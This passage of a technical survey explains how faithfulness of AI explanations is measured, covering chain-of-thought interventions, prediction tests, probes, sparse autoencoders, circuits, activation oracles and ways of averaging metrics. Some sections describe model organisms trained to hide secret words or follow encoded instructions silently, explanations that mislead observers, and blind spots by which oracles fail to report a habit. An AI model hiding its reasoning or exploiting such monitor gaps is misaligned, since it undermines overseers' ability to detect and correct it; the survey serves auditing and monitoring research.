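| Paraphrasing | Reword it but keep the meaning | The answer stays the same |

A yes-or-no result misses smaller effects, so Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, also measured probabilities. Let z be the probability of the original answer with the original chain, and z′ its probability with the altered chain. They report the fall in probability, the fall in its logarithm, and whether another answer became the most likely:

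Δp = z − z′

Δlog p = log z − log z′

Suppose the coding assistant's notes say that the user means the local branches, and the tester changes "local" to "shared". If the probability of the local-only command falls from 0.9 to 0.6, Δp is 0.3 and Δlog p is about 0.41, even though the command is still the most likely. If the probability stays at 0.9, the assistant did not rely on that word.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Resck and colleagues gave four small models the same questions in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On factual subjects such as medicine and world religions, this changed the probability of the answer in 4% of English cases and 35% of Yoruba cases. On mathematics and logic, the share also rose in languages with less available text, but only about half as steeply,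 and the individual changes were smaller, so the average effect was roughly the same across languages. The researchers suggest that the models could recall the facts in English but had to work them out in Yoruba, because they had been trained on much less Yoruba text.

One weakness of the comparison is that the models produced usable reasoning and answers for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. But the general point seems right. A model may be able to answer easy questions without its reasoning, so the choice of questions can raise or lower the score. For example, a coding assistant would probably issue many of the same routine commands whatever its notes contained.

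Studies can also score the same intervention in opposite ways. The paraphrases in Resck and colleagues' study changed the text so much that they altered the answer twice as often as the inserted mistakes did. The researchers therefore treated paraphrasing as corruption and counted a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, whereas the original test counts it as a sign of unfaithfulness. A team that averaged "paraphrasing" scores from both kinds of study would be combining scores with opposite meanings.

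Other versions look at individual steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) scores whether each step is necessary and whether it is sufficient, using only the model's inputs and outputs. A team that rents its model could run a test like this if the provider released the full chain. Tutek and colleagues alter the model's weights, rather than the text, so that the model loses the knowledge in one step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that training a model to do better on one such metric may not improve its score on the others.

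None of these interventions shows whether the chain reveals everything that influenced the answer. The list of shared branches would pass these tests because changing it would change the command, even though the chain omits the planted note that produced the list. The chain about the professor could fail them even though it mentions the hint, because the model might choose B whatever the chemical analysis contained.

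### Measures without planted cues

Designing a hint or a convincing mistake for every task takes work. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that apply to any task. They treat a faithful chain of thought as a channel that carries the relevant information from the prompt P, through the chain C, to the answer A. This gives three requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
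|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain alone largely determines the answer |
| Completeness | Once the chain is known, the prompt adds little information about the answer |
| Necessity | Changing the chain changes the answer |

One measure of necessity, called KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain:

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model chooses between two options and gives option B a probability of 0.9 with the chain and 0.6 without it, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. A higher value should mean the model depends more on its chain.

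To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two open-weight models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. They used four language models to judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found that 89.4% of the chains from Qwen3-8B did, compared with 54.3% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency measure also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, as did two measures based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the chain. KL-Nec separated the models clearly but in the wrong direction, scoring the chains from Qwen3-8B as less necessary.

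Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and unreliable on its own. A possible reason is that the prompt and the chain can each be enough to produce the answer. If a chain explicitly repeats a hint from the prompt and follows it, hiding the chain barely changes the answer, because the hint is still in the prompt. The chain then looks unnecessary because it accurately states where the answer came from. Comprehensiveness fails in the same way when either of two words is enough to produce the answer.

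A related measure, which hides the prompt instead of the chain, became hard to interpret when the model was nearly certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues found that its value then depended heavily on how certain the model was, but did not consistently rise or fall with certainty. Well-trained models often give confident answers, so this would affect many practical uses.

The validation used only two models, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The reference ranking also came from a hint test, which measures disclosure, while KL-Nec is meant to measure reliance. A model could disclose more than another but rely less on its reasoning, so KL-Nec's reversed ranking is a warning but not proof that it fails to measure reliance.

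### Prediction tests

A prediction test can score both self-explanations and chains of thought. An observer, usually another language model, sees a question and the tested model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation describes how the model decides, predictions made with it should be right more often. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same design to compare self-explanations with feature attributions put into words.

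Mayne and colleagues score the improvement with Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy is 0.80 without the explanation and 0.86 with it, NSG is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. The explanations removed 30% of the errors, net of any new ones they caused. The same six-point gain from a starting accuracy of 0.50 would give an NSG of only 0.12. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

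The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In one dataset, the first question briefly describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The second describes another real patient from the dataset who differs in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers.

Accuracy gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across the models, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 37%. Average NSG by dataset ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. No explanation could reach 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness limits NSG to about 78%, and the measured value was 36%.

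Any sensible explanation might produce part of the gain, even if it doesn't describe the model's own process. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
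| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations scored higher in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage is only 2 to 4 points, and an outsider's explanation achieved about nine-tenths of the score, so a high NSG is weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning. The outsider's account may often be accurate, since models trained on similar data may decide in similar ways. A team that wants to know what self-explanations add should still run this control and compare the scores.

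### Explanations that mislead

An average gain can hide individual explanations that mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The smallest models had the highest rates, while most of the leading models had rates between 6% and 9%.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car about to hit pedestrians should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the same principle implied going straight again, but the model swerved. It let the men die both times, which observers could not have predicted from its stated principle.

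Such cases may matter more to a monitoring team than the average does. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG measures average performance and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. Their models also had no obvious reason to hide anything, and a model trying to avoid detection might produce more misleading explanations.

The average gain may not carry over to other tasks. Karvonen and colleagues ran a prediction test on explanations of more varied model behaviour, with five observers ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary self-explanations did not improve the observers' predictions. Explanations from models they had trained to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones worse, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often false. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain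 why earlier results were positive. A patient description has a handful of features, so an explanation can name the ones that mattered, but there is no such short list for an agent's decision to delete a branch.

### Human readers

Results also depend on the observer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both language models and people as observers on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The weaker observer had more room to improve, so a team could get a larger gain just by choosing a weaker observer.

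People gained far less. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study was small and used an old model, and the participants may have become more confident partly because they were answering a second time. But if alert reviewers reacted the same way, explanations would make them much more confident in their decisions while barely improving their accuracy.

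The participants' notes suggest that people predicted the model's answers well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the model's next answer. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

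Language models were a poor substitute for people in this study. On the questions that both answered, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If people will read the explanations in production, the team should run the prediction test with people.

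## Scoring techniques that read activations

A probe outputs a number, without reasons that a tester could check against a hint or show to an observer. Other techniques that read activations output lists of features, sets of components or answers to questions. Each kind of output represents a different claim about the model, so each needs its own test. The outputs below are invented for the branch request.

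| Reader | Example output | What must be true for it to be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.83 for "affects a shared server" | The model uses the information that the probe detects |
| Sparse autoencoder | Active features labelled "deletion" and "version control" | The model computes with these features, and the labels fit them |
| Circuit | 40 components and the connections between them | These components carry out the behaviour |
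| Activation oracle | "The model expects the user to mean local branches" | The activations contain this, and the oracle did not guess it |

### Information that is present and information that is used

Suppose the team trains a probe to detect commands that affect a shared server, and the probe is right on 95% of new examples. The activations must then contain that information, but it may not affect which commands the assistant runs. Any mention of a server in the prompt will probably leave some trace in the activations, even if it has no effect on the output.

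Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of a model to hide a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Probes identified the word almost perfectly, even from activations recorded while the models answered unrelated questions. The models didn't need the word for those questions, so Bersia and Gaintseva treat the result as evidence that the activations carry a lasting trace of the word, not that the models were using it. The probes may also have learned to recognise each model instead of detecting the word, because examples from the same models appeared in both the training and the test data.

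To find out whether the assistant uses the information, the team can remove it and see whether the assistant behaves differently:

1. Divide the probe's weights w by their length to get a direction u of length 1.
2. While the model runs, replace each activation h at the probe's layer with h′ = h − (u·h)u.
3. Measure how often the assistant now deletes shared branches on a fixed set of requests.
4. Repeat with random directions in place of u.
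5. Train a classifier on the text alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's.

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then u·h = 2 and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The subtraction makes u·h′ = 0 for every input, so the probe now always gives the score σ(b).

Suppose the assistant normally deletes shared branches in 10% of the test requests, and in 30% after the team removes the direction. If removing random directions instead leaves the rate between 9% and 12%, the assistant was probably using the information to hold back. If removing random directions also raises the rate to 30%, the team has merely damaged the model.

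Random directions can be too weak a control, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction takes away on average 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length, or about 0.02%. Removing the probe's direction may take away far more and do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control subtracts a vector of the same length along each random direction. The team could also remove the direction of an unrelated probe, such as one that detects whether the prompt is in French.

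If the behaviour does not change, the assistant may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Similarly, removing one word from a prompt may change nothing if either of two words is enough to produce the behaviour. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup components in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Removing one component at a time found them poorly, scoring between 0.60 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that accounted for combined removals scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

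If the text classifier in step 5 is also right 95% of the time, the team has learned nothing from the probe that it could not have learned from the text, although the probe may take less compute to run.

A probe that fails the removal test can still make a good monitor. Kramár and colleagues' probes for cyberattack requests only need to separate attacks from harmless prompts, whether or not Gemini uses that information. But the team should run the removal test before telling a reviewer that the assistant acted because of something the probe detected.

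### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the features for an activation x as

f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

where training sets W, b₁ and b₂, and g traditionally turns negative values into zero. The features are only numbers. To label one, researchers usually collect the text on which it is most active and ask a language model what the examples have in common.

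A feature's label may fit the examples that activate it strongly but not those that activate it weakly. The features also never add up exactly to the original activation, and the remainder has no label. Training can split one concept across several features, or let a narrow feature take over some of the cases a broad one would cover. For instance, a "deletion" feature might stay inactive when the assistant deletes a branch because a "branch commands" feature already covers that case. A monitor that tracked only the "deletion" feature would miss the command.

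A model may not use a feature even if the feature is well labelled. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, tested whether changing a feature had the effect that changing the matching concept should have. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's raw neurons, and a method trained with labels did best. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 raw neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a model's behaviour on a grammar task, choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are". A label makes a feature easier to read than a neuron, which makes an explanation more plausible, but these results give little reason to think it also makes the explanation more faithful.

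### The circuit recovery score

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. To test the claim, they leave the circuit running, replace the activations everywhere else and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

recovery = (F(circuit) − F(nothing)) ÷ (F(model) − F(nothing))

F measures the behaviour, usually as the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for another. F(nothing) is the value when the tester replaces every component. For the coding assistant, F could be the raw score for deleting the shared branches minus the raw score for deleting only the local ones. If F is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 with every component replaced, recovery is (3.3 − 0.5) ÷ (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

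A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that suppress the behaviour. For example, if F(circuit) were 4.7, recovery would be 1.2. Mueller and colleagues therefore summarise a discovery method's circuits across ten sizes with two measures. The first is the area under the recovery curve, where higher is better, so a score of 1.2 improves the result. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is best, so the same score worsens it. A team investigating why the assistant deleted shared branches would want the second measure, because the components that made deletion less likely are part of the explanation.

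Recovery tests whether the circuit is enough, as sufficiency does for words. Arora and colleagues also run the counterpart of comprehensiveness, replacing the circuit and keeping everything else, which should give a recovery of 0. As with words, the two tests can disagree. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), one set of attention heads (components that move information between words) recovered the most behaviour in several languages when only that set was kept, but removing it did much less harm than removing the proposed circuit.

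The score becomes unstable when F(nothing) is close to F(model). If they are 3.9 and 4.0, raising F(circuit) from 3.9 to 4.0 moves recovery from 0 to 1. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimated how much the same circuit's score can differ between two sets of test examples. The median difference was 5.6 percentage points, but it was about 122 points in one case where the denominator was close to zero.

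### How the choice of ablation moves the score

Replacing activations in this way is called ablation. Testers usually replace them with zeros, the mean over many prompts, or the activations from one other prompt (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that scores for well-known circuits depend heavily on choices such as this one.

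The choice between replacing activations with their mean and replacing them with zeros partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. If every prompt in the test set is about deleting branches, the mean activation still carries that topic. The circuit only has to account for what varies between prompts, such as whether the user means the local or the shared copies. Zeros remove both the topic and whatever the model needs for ordinary grammar, so the circuit has to do much more. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 with mean ablation, while accuracy in the larger models collapsed almost completely with zero ablation.

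Lower scores would matter less if circuits stayed in the same order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size, made by swapping components in and out of known circuits. Their faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's. The table gives the share of pairs in which the circuit with the higher score did worse on new prompts.

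| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Name the person who receives something | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Complete a code description | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predict a letter of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Resampling looks best, but the comparison favoured it because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit did better on new prompts. Scores based on means or zeros had to predict a result obtained under different conditions. Most of the errors under resampling were also small, with a median difference of at most one percentage point, compared with 14 points for zeros.

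The errors also occurred among circuits that automated methods had found. Under resampling, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of these circuits were in the wrong order, depending on the method. To find the cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original activations outside the circuits, which corrected the order in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, so some successes were likely, but they only counted a correction if it also worked on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced activations caused the errors, at least in the cases they selected.

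A circuit can also recover a behaviour without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that, for most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of components of the same size and type. But with one widely used discovery method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of the same general-purpose components, and a comparison with random components would not reveal this overlap.

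Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that differently worded prompts for the same task also tend to activate different circuits, so a circuit that explains "clean up old branches" may not explain "get rid of anything stale".

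### Activation oracles on auditing tasks

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model with extra training. The tester records activations from the original model, inserts them into the copy at placeholder positions in a prompt and adds a question in plain language. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples. The oracles answered questions about a model's instructions, classified text and predicted the words before or after a passage.

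Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on four auditing tasks, in which the tool has to uncover a secret that the tester has trained into a model.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best other method that uses internals |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never writes | 21% | 4% |
| An encoded instruction that the model follows silently | 59% | 52% |
| The kind of harmful advice that a model had learned to give | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

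On the fourth task, identifying which gender the model assumed the user to be, the oracle also beat the other methods that use internals. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat every method, including those that only query the model. That is impressive for a tool that needs only one question, since the other methods needed pipelines tuned for each task. But it missed the secret word about four times in five. The score of 2 out of 5 means the tool identified the topic of the advice, such as risky investments, without detecting that anything was wrong with the model.

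These tests resemble hint tests, and their results depend on how the tester planted the secret. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models with planted habits, using a simpler tool that converts activations directly into words. The tool was more successful at recovering the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool's score on an auditing task therefore depends partly on the test model.

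An oracle can also answer correctly without revealing anything beyond the text, by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, along with their tendency to be vague and to make things up. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by training models on facts about invented people, then showing them only a person's name. The oracles for open-weight models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% without oracle training, so they were reading some information from the activations that was not in the prompt, but not much.

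### Guesses and confidence

Oracles rarely indicate which of their answers are guesses. Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs often answered even when confidence was low, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. When the tester could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one directly was the most accurate method on all four oracles, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods did.

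The coding team could do this by asking whether the assistant expects to delete "local" or "shared" branches and comparing the oracle's raw scores for the two words. The order of the options may affect the scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle its question in both orders to correct for a bias towards the later option. If "shared" leads by 1.5 when it comes second and trails by 0.5 when it comes first, its average lead is 0.5. Asking in only one order would have given either a lead three times as large or a lead for "local".

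### Blind spots in trained oracles

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether an oracle trained on a team's own version of a model reads that version best. They used their secret-word models, all based on Qwen3-8B, and compared three oracles that differed only in which model had supplied the training activations. The results here are for models trained to give helpful hints, using only data from the word game.

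| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The oracle trained on the matching model did worst, but mostly just on that model's hidden word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

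A probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations with well above chance accuracy, although the oracle did not report it. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in a group of middle layers, the probability of the right word rose again. One plausible explanation is that the word was present throughout training but never helped answer a training question, so the oracle learned not to use it.

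The study used one base model and five secret words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret. It is unclear how often the same thing happens with less artificial secrets. But the risk is serious for a monitoring team, because a habit the assistant shows all the time would also be present throughout the training of an oracle built for it. The team could plant a known habit in a copy of the assistant, train an oracle on that copy and check whether the oracle reports the habit. It could also keep an oracle trained on the original model for comparison. Without such checks, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activations do not contain it.

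Training data can limit a reader in other ways. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) describes a tool that needs no training. A language model searches a database of 26 million activations for ones similar to the target and identifies what their source texts have in common. The tool outperformed both an oracle and a sparse autoencoder at naming the main concepts in a passage. It initially did badly on summaries of US bills because the database contained few legal documents, and adding more fixed the problem. An oracle or autoencoder with the same gap would need retraining, and its users might not notice the gap until it missed something.

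### What the scores have in common with other kinds

Most of these scores have a rough counterpart among the tests for feature attributions and written explanations.

| Score | What it tests | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour after removing a direction | Whether the model uses the information | Comprehensiveness |
| Circuit recovery | Whether the components are enough | Sufficiency |
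| Oracle accuracy on planted secrets | Whether the reader reports a known fact | Hint test |
| Probe accuracy | Whether the information is present | None |

The first two have the same problems as removing words, including backups and the choice of replacement. The third relies on planted facts, as hint tests do, but unlike Young's hint tests, it doesn't require showing that the secret changed the particular output being examined.

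Probe accuracy measures how well a probe's output matches labels, not whether the model uses the information the probe detects, so it is not a faithfulness score. A probe with 99% accuracy may detect something the model ignores, while one with 75% accuracy may lie along the direction that leads the model to run a command. A team that treated accuracy as faithfulness would then rank the less faithful probe higher.

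## Averaging scores within one kind of technique

Suppose the team is choosing between three feature attribution methods, A, B and C, and has scored them on the same prompts with three metrics. One of these, rank correlation, measures how well a method's ranking of the words matches how much the model's score falls when the tester removes each word. All the numbers are invented.

| Technique | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
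|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.8 |

A is best on comprehensiveness and worst on the other two metrics, B is the reverse, and C is second on everything. To reduce each row to one number, the team has to:

1. Align the directions, so that higher is better on every metric.
2. Choose a scale.
3. Choose a summary, such as the mean, the median or the mean rank.
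4. Decide how much weight each metric gets.
5. Estimate how uncertain the result is.

The first four steps involve enough reasonable choices to put any of the three techniques first.

### Directions and scales

To align the directions, the team usually only needs to negate metrics such as infidelity, for which lower scores mean more faithful explanations. But studies can score the same test in opposite directions, as they do with paraphrased chains of thought, so the team should check which direction each study uses.

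With infidelity negated, B has the highest raw mean, at −0.05, against −0.26 for C and −0.70 for A. This is mostly because infidelity varies by 2.0 across the three techniques, while the other two metrics vary by 0.30 or less. If the team divided infidelity by 100, which changes only its units, C would have the highest mean, at 0.334, and B the lowest, at 0.280. Such changes happen easily. Infidelity is a squared quantity, so expressing the model's score as a percentage instead of a probability multiplies infidelity by 10,000.

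Real scores can differ even more in scale. In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues compared attribution methods on image and text classifiers using five metrics. On one image classifier, the standard deviation of infidelity across methods was 86.5, and they had to cut their chart off at 0.2 to keep the other values visible. A raw mean of the metrics on that classifier would have depended almost entirely on infidelity.

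They therefore standardised each metric before adding the scores up:

z = (score − mean of all techniques) ÷ standard deviation of all techniques

Min-max scaling is a common alternative. It gives the worst technique on each metric 0 and the best 1:

scaled score = (score − worst score) ÷ (best score − worst score)

For example, C's min-max score on comprehensiveness is (0.62 − 0.40) ÷ (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.733. C has the highest average on both scales. Its min-max average is 0.711, compared with 0.667 for B.

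However, both scales depend on which other techniques the team tested. Suppose it adds a poor technique, D, with scores of 0.00, 0.20 and 3.0. D matches A's worst scores on two metrics and is far below the others on comprehensiveness. B's scaled comprehensiveness score rises from 0 to 0.571 because B is no longer the worst. B's average rises to 0.857 and C's only to 0.762, so B overtakes C. The same reversal happens with z-scores, so testing a technique the team would never use could change its choice between B and C.

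Fixed reference points avoid this. The team can give 0 to a random explanation and 1 to the best score it believes any explanation could reach:

scaled score = (score − random score) ÷ (ceiling − random score)

Suppose random explanations score 0.30 on comprehensiveness, 0 on rank correlation and 3.0 on infidelity, and the ceilings are 0.80, 1 and 0. C then averages 0.480, B 0.439 and A 0.333. Adding D does not change these averages. This scale also shows that A is no better than random on infidelity and that D is worse than random on comprehensiveness.

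Comparing a raw score with a random control can change how good the score looks. On one classifier, Li and colleagues removed the most important pixels first and recorded the average fall in the model's score. Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that a late layer of the network responds to, scored 0.628, only slightly above the 0.599 for random maps. A second metric repeats the removal with the least important pixels first and compares the two curves. On that metric, Grad-CAM scored 0.424 and random maps scored 0.008. For self-explanations, another model's explanation can serve as the control.

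The best achievable score is harder to find than the random score. The team can try every ordering of the words in a short prompt, but not in a long one. Zero infidelity may also be impossible, as it was in the two-word models. If the lowest achievable infidelity were 1.0, B would average 0.550 and C 0.547, putting B slightly ahead.

Ranking discards the sizes of the scores. B ranks third, first and first, for a mean rank of 1.67. C's mean rank is 2 and A's is 2.33.

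| Scale | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, infidelity negated | −0.70 | −0.05 | −0.26 | B |
| Raw, infidelity divided by 100 | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.334 | C |
| z-scores | −0.56 | 0.23 | 0.33 | C |
| z-scores, with D in the test | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.65 | B |
| Min-max | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.711 | C |
| Min-max, with D in the test | 0.333 | 0.857 | 0.762 | B |
| Random to ceiling | 0.333 | 0.439 | 0.480 | C |
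| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | B |

Changing a metric's unit doesn't affect ranks, and B still leads when D is included. But ranks also depend on which techniques are compared. Suppose the team adds two techniques with comprehensiveness scores of 0.50 and 0.55, both worse than C on the other metrics. B then drops from third to fifth on comprehensiveness, so its mean rank becomes 2.33, and C wins with 2. Ranks also treat a gap of 0.001 the same as a gap of 0.3, which makes them a poor choice when several techniques are nearly tied.

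### Medians and weights

The median reduces the influence of a single strange metric, but with only three metrics it can hide a serious weakness. B's min-max scores are 0, 1 and 1, so its median is 1, the highest possible score, even though B is the worst of the three techniques on comprehensiveness.

Equal weights are also a choice, because the team decides which metrics to include. Suppose it adds a fourth metric that ranks the techniques in the same order as comprehensiveness (A, C, B). All three techniques then have a mean rank of 2, because the comprehensiveness ordering is counted twice and makes up half the total.

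Let w be the weight on comprehensiveness, with the rest split equally between the other two metrics. On mean rank, B wins when w is below 0.5 and A wins when it is above, while C never wins outright. On min-max scores, C wins when w is between about 0.29 and 0.72. A technique that is second-best on every metric, like C, therefore does much better on min-max scores, because they reflect how close it is to the best.

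Published averages can contain this kind of double counting. Two of the five metrics in M4's total depend on removing the most important features first. They correlate at only 0.29, so the overlap did less harm than one might expect. Saifullah and colleagues ran two of their metrics on documents at three removal levels each, and the rankings hardly changed between levels. Counting each level separately would have tripled the weight of those two metrics without adding much information. A team can limit double counting by grouping similar metrics, averaging within each group and then averaging the groups. In the example, grouping the fourth metric with comprehensiveness puts B back at 1.67.

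### LATEC

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) examined how often metrics agree enough for an average to be meaningful. It tested 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure whether an explanation stays stable under small changes, and three measure how simple it is. The study covers ordinary images, three-dimensional volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as points in space. It uses three datasets and three models for each type of data.

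Some methods work only on certain models or data, which leaves 378 combinations of method, model and dataset. Applying 20 metrics to each gives 7,560 sets of scores. Each set covers 50 inputs, for a total of 378,000 scores.

For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks from different metrics varied less than random ranks would. The table gives the results for faithfulness on images. The second column shows the share of settings (pairs of a dataset and a model) in which the metrics agreed significantly better than chance. The last two columns come from a ranking over all the image settings combined.

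| Method | Metrics agreed better than chance | Mean rank out of 17 | Standard deviation of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 67% | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Expected gradients | 100% | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Input × gradient | 22% | 7.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepLIFT | 22% | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 33% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| LRP attention | 17% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 22% | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Score-CAM | 11% | 7.9 | 4.9 |
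| Grad-CAM | 56% | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Attention rollout | 17% | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Occlusion | 0% | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Raw attention | 17% | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 56% | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| Saliency | 67% | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| LRP | 22% | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 78% | 14.3 | 2.7 |
| LIME | 56% | 14.7 | 2.9 |

The average share was 44% for the 14 methods that do not rely on attention. Because the test used a 10% significance level, random ranks would pass about one time in ten, so shares of 11% or 22% are weak evidence of agreement. The figures for the three attention methods look wrong, since each method had only three settings, which cannot produce a share of 17%.

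Agreement between metrics doesn't show that a method is good. The metrics agreed about KernelSHAP and LIME largely because they ranked both near the bottom. A method's ranks also have less room to vary near either end of the ranking, which makes the test easier to pass.

The mean rank is least informative in the middle of the table. DeepLIFT and LRP attention both have a mean rank of 7.5. DeepLIFT's ranks are mostly between 6 and 12, so the mean describes them fairly well. LRP attention ranked first on three metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. Its ranks have a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with about 4.9 for random ranks. A team that chose LRP attention for its mean rank would be relying almost entirely on which metrics the benchmark included.

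Klein and colleagues conclude that a metric tends to favour methods that work the way it does, which explains some of the disagreement. Occlusion, for example, computes its attributions by replacing whole regions of the image. It ranked third on a metric that also replaces whole regions, but fifteenth and sixteenth on two metrics that remove individual pixels.

### LATEC's scheme for averaging

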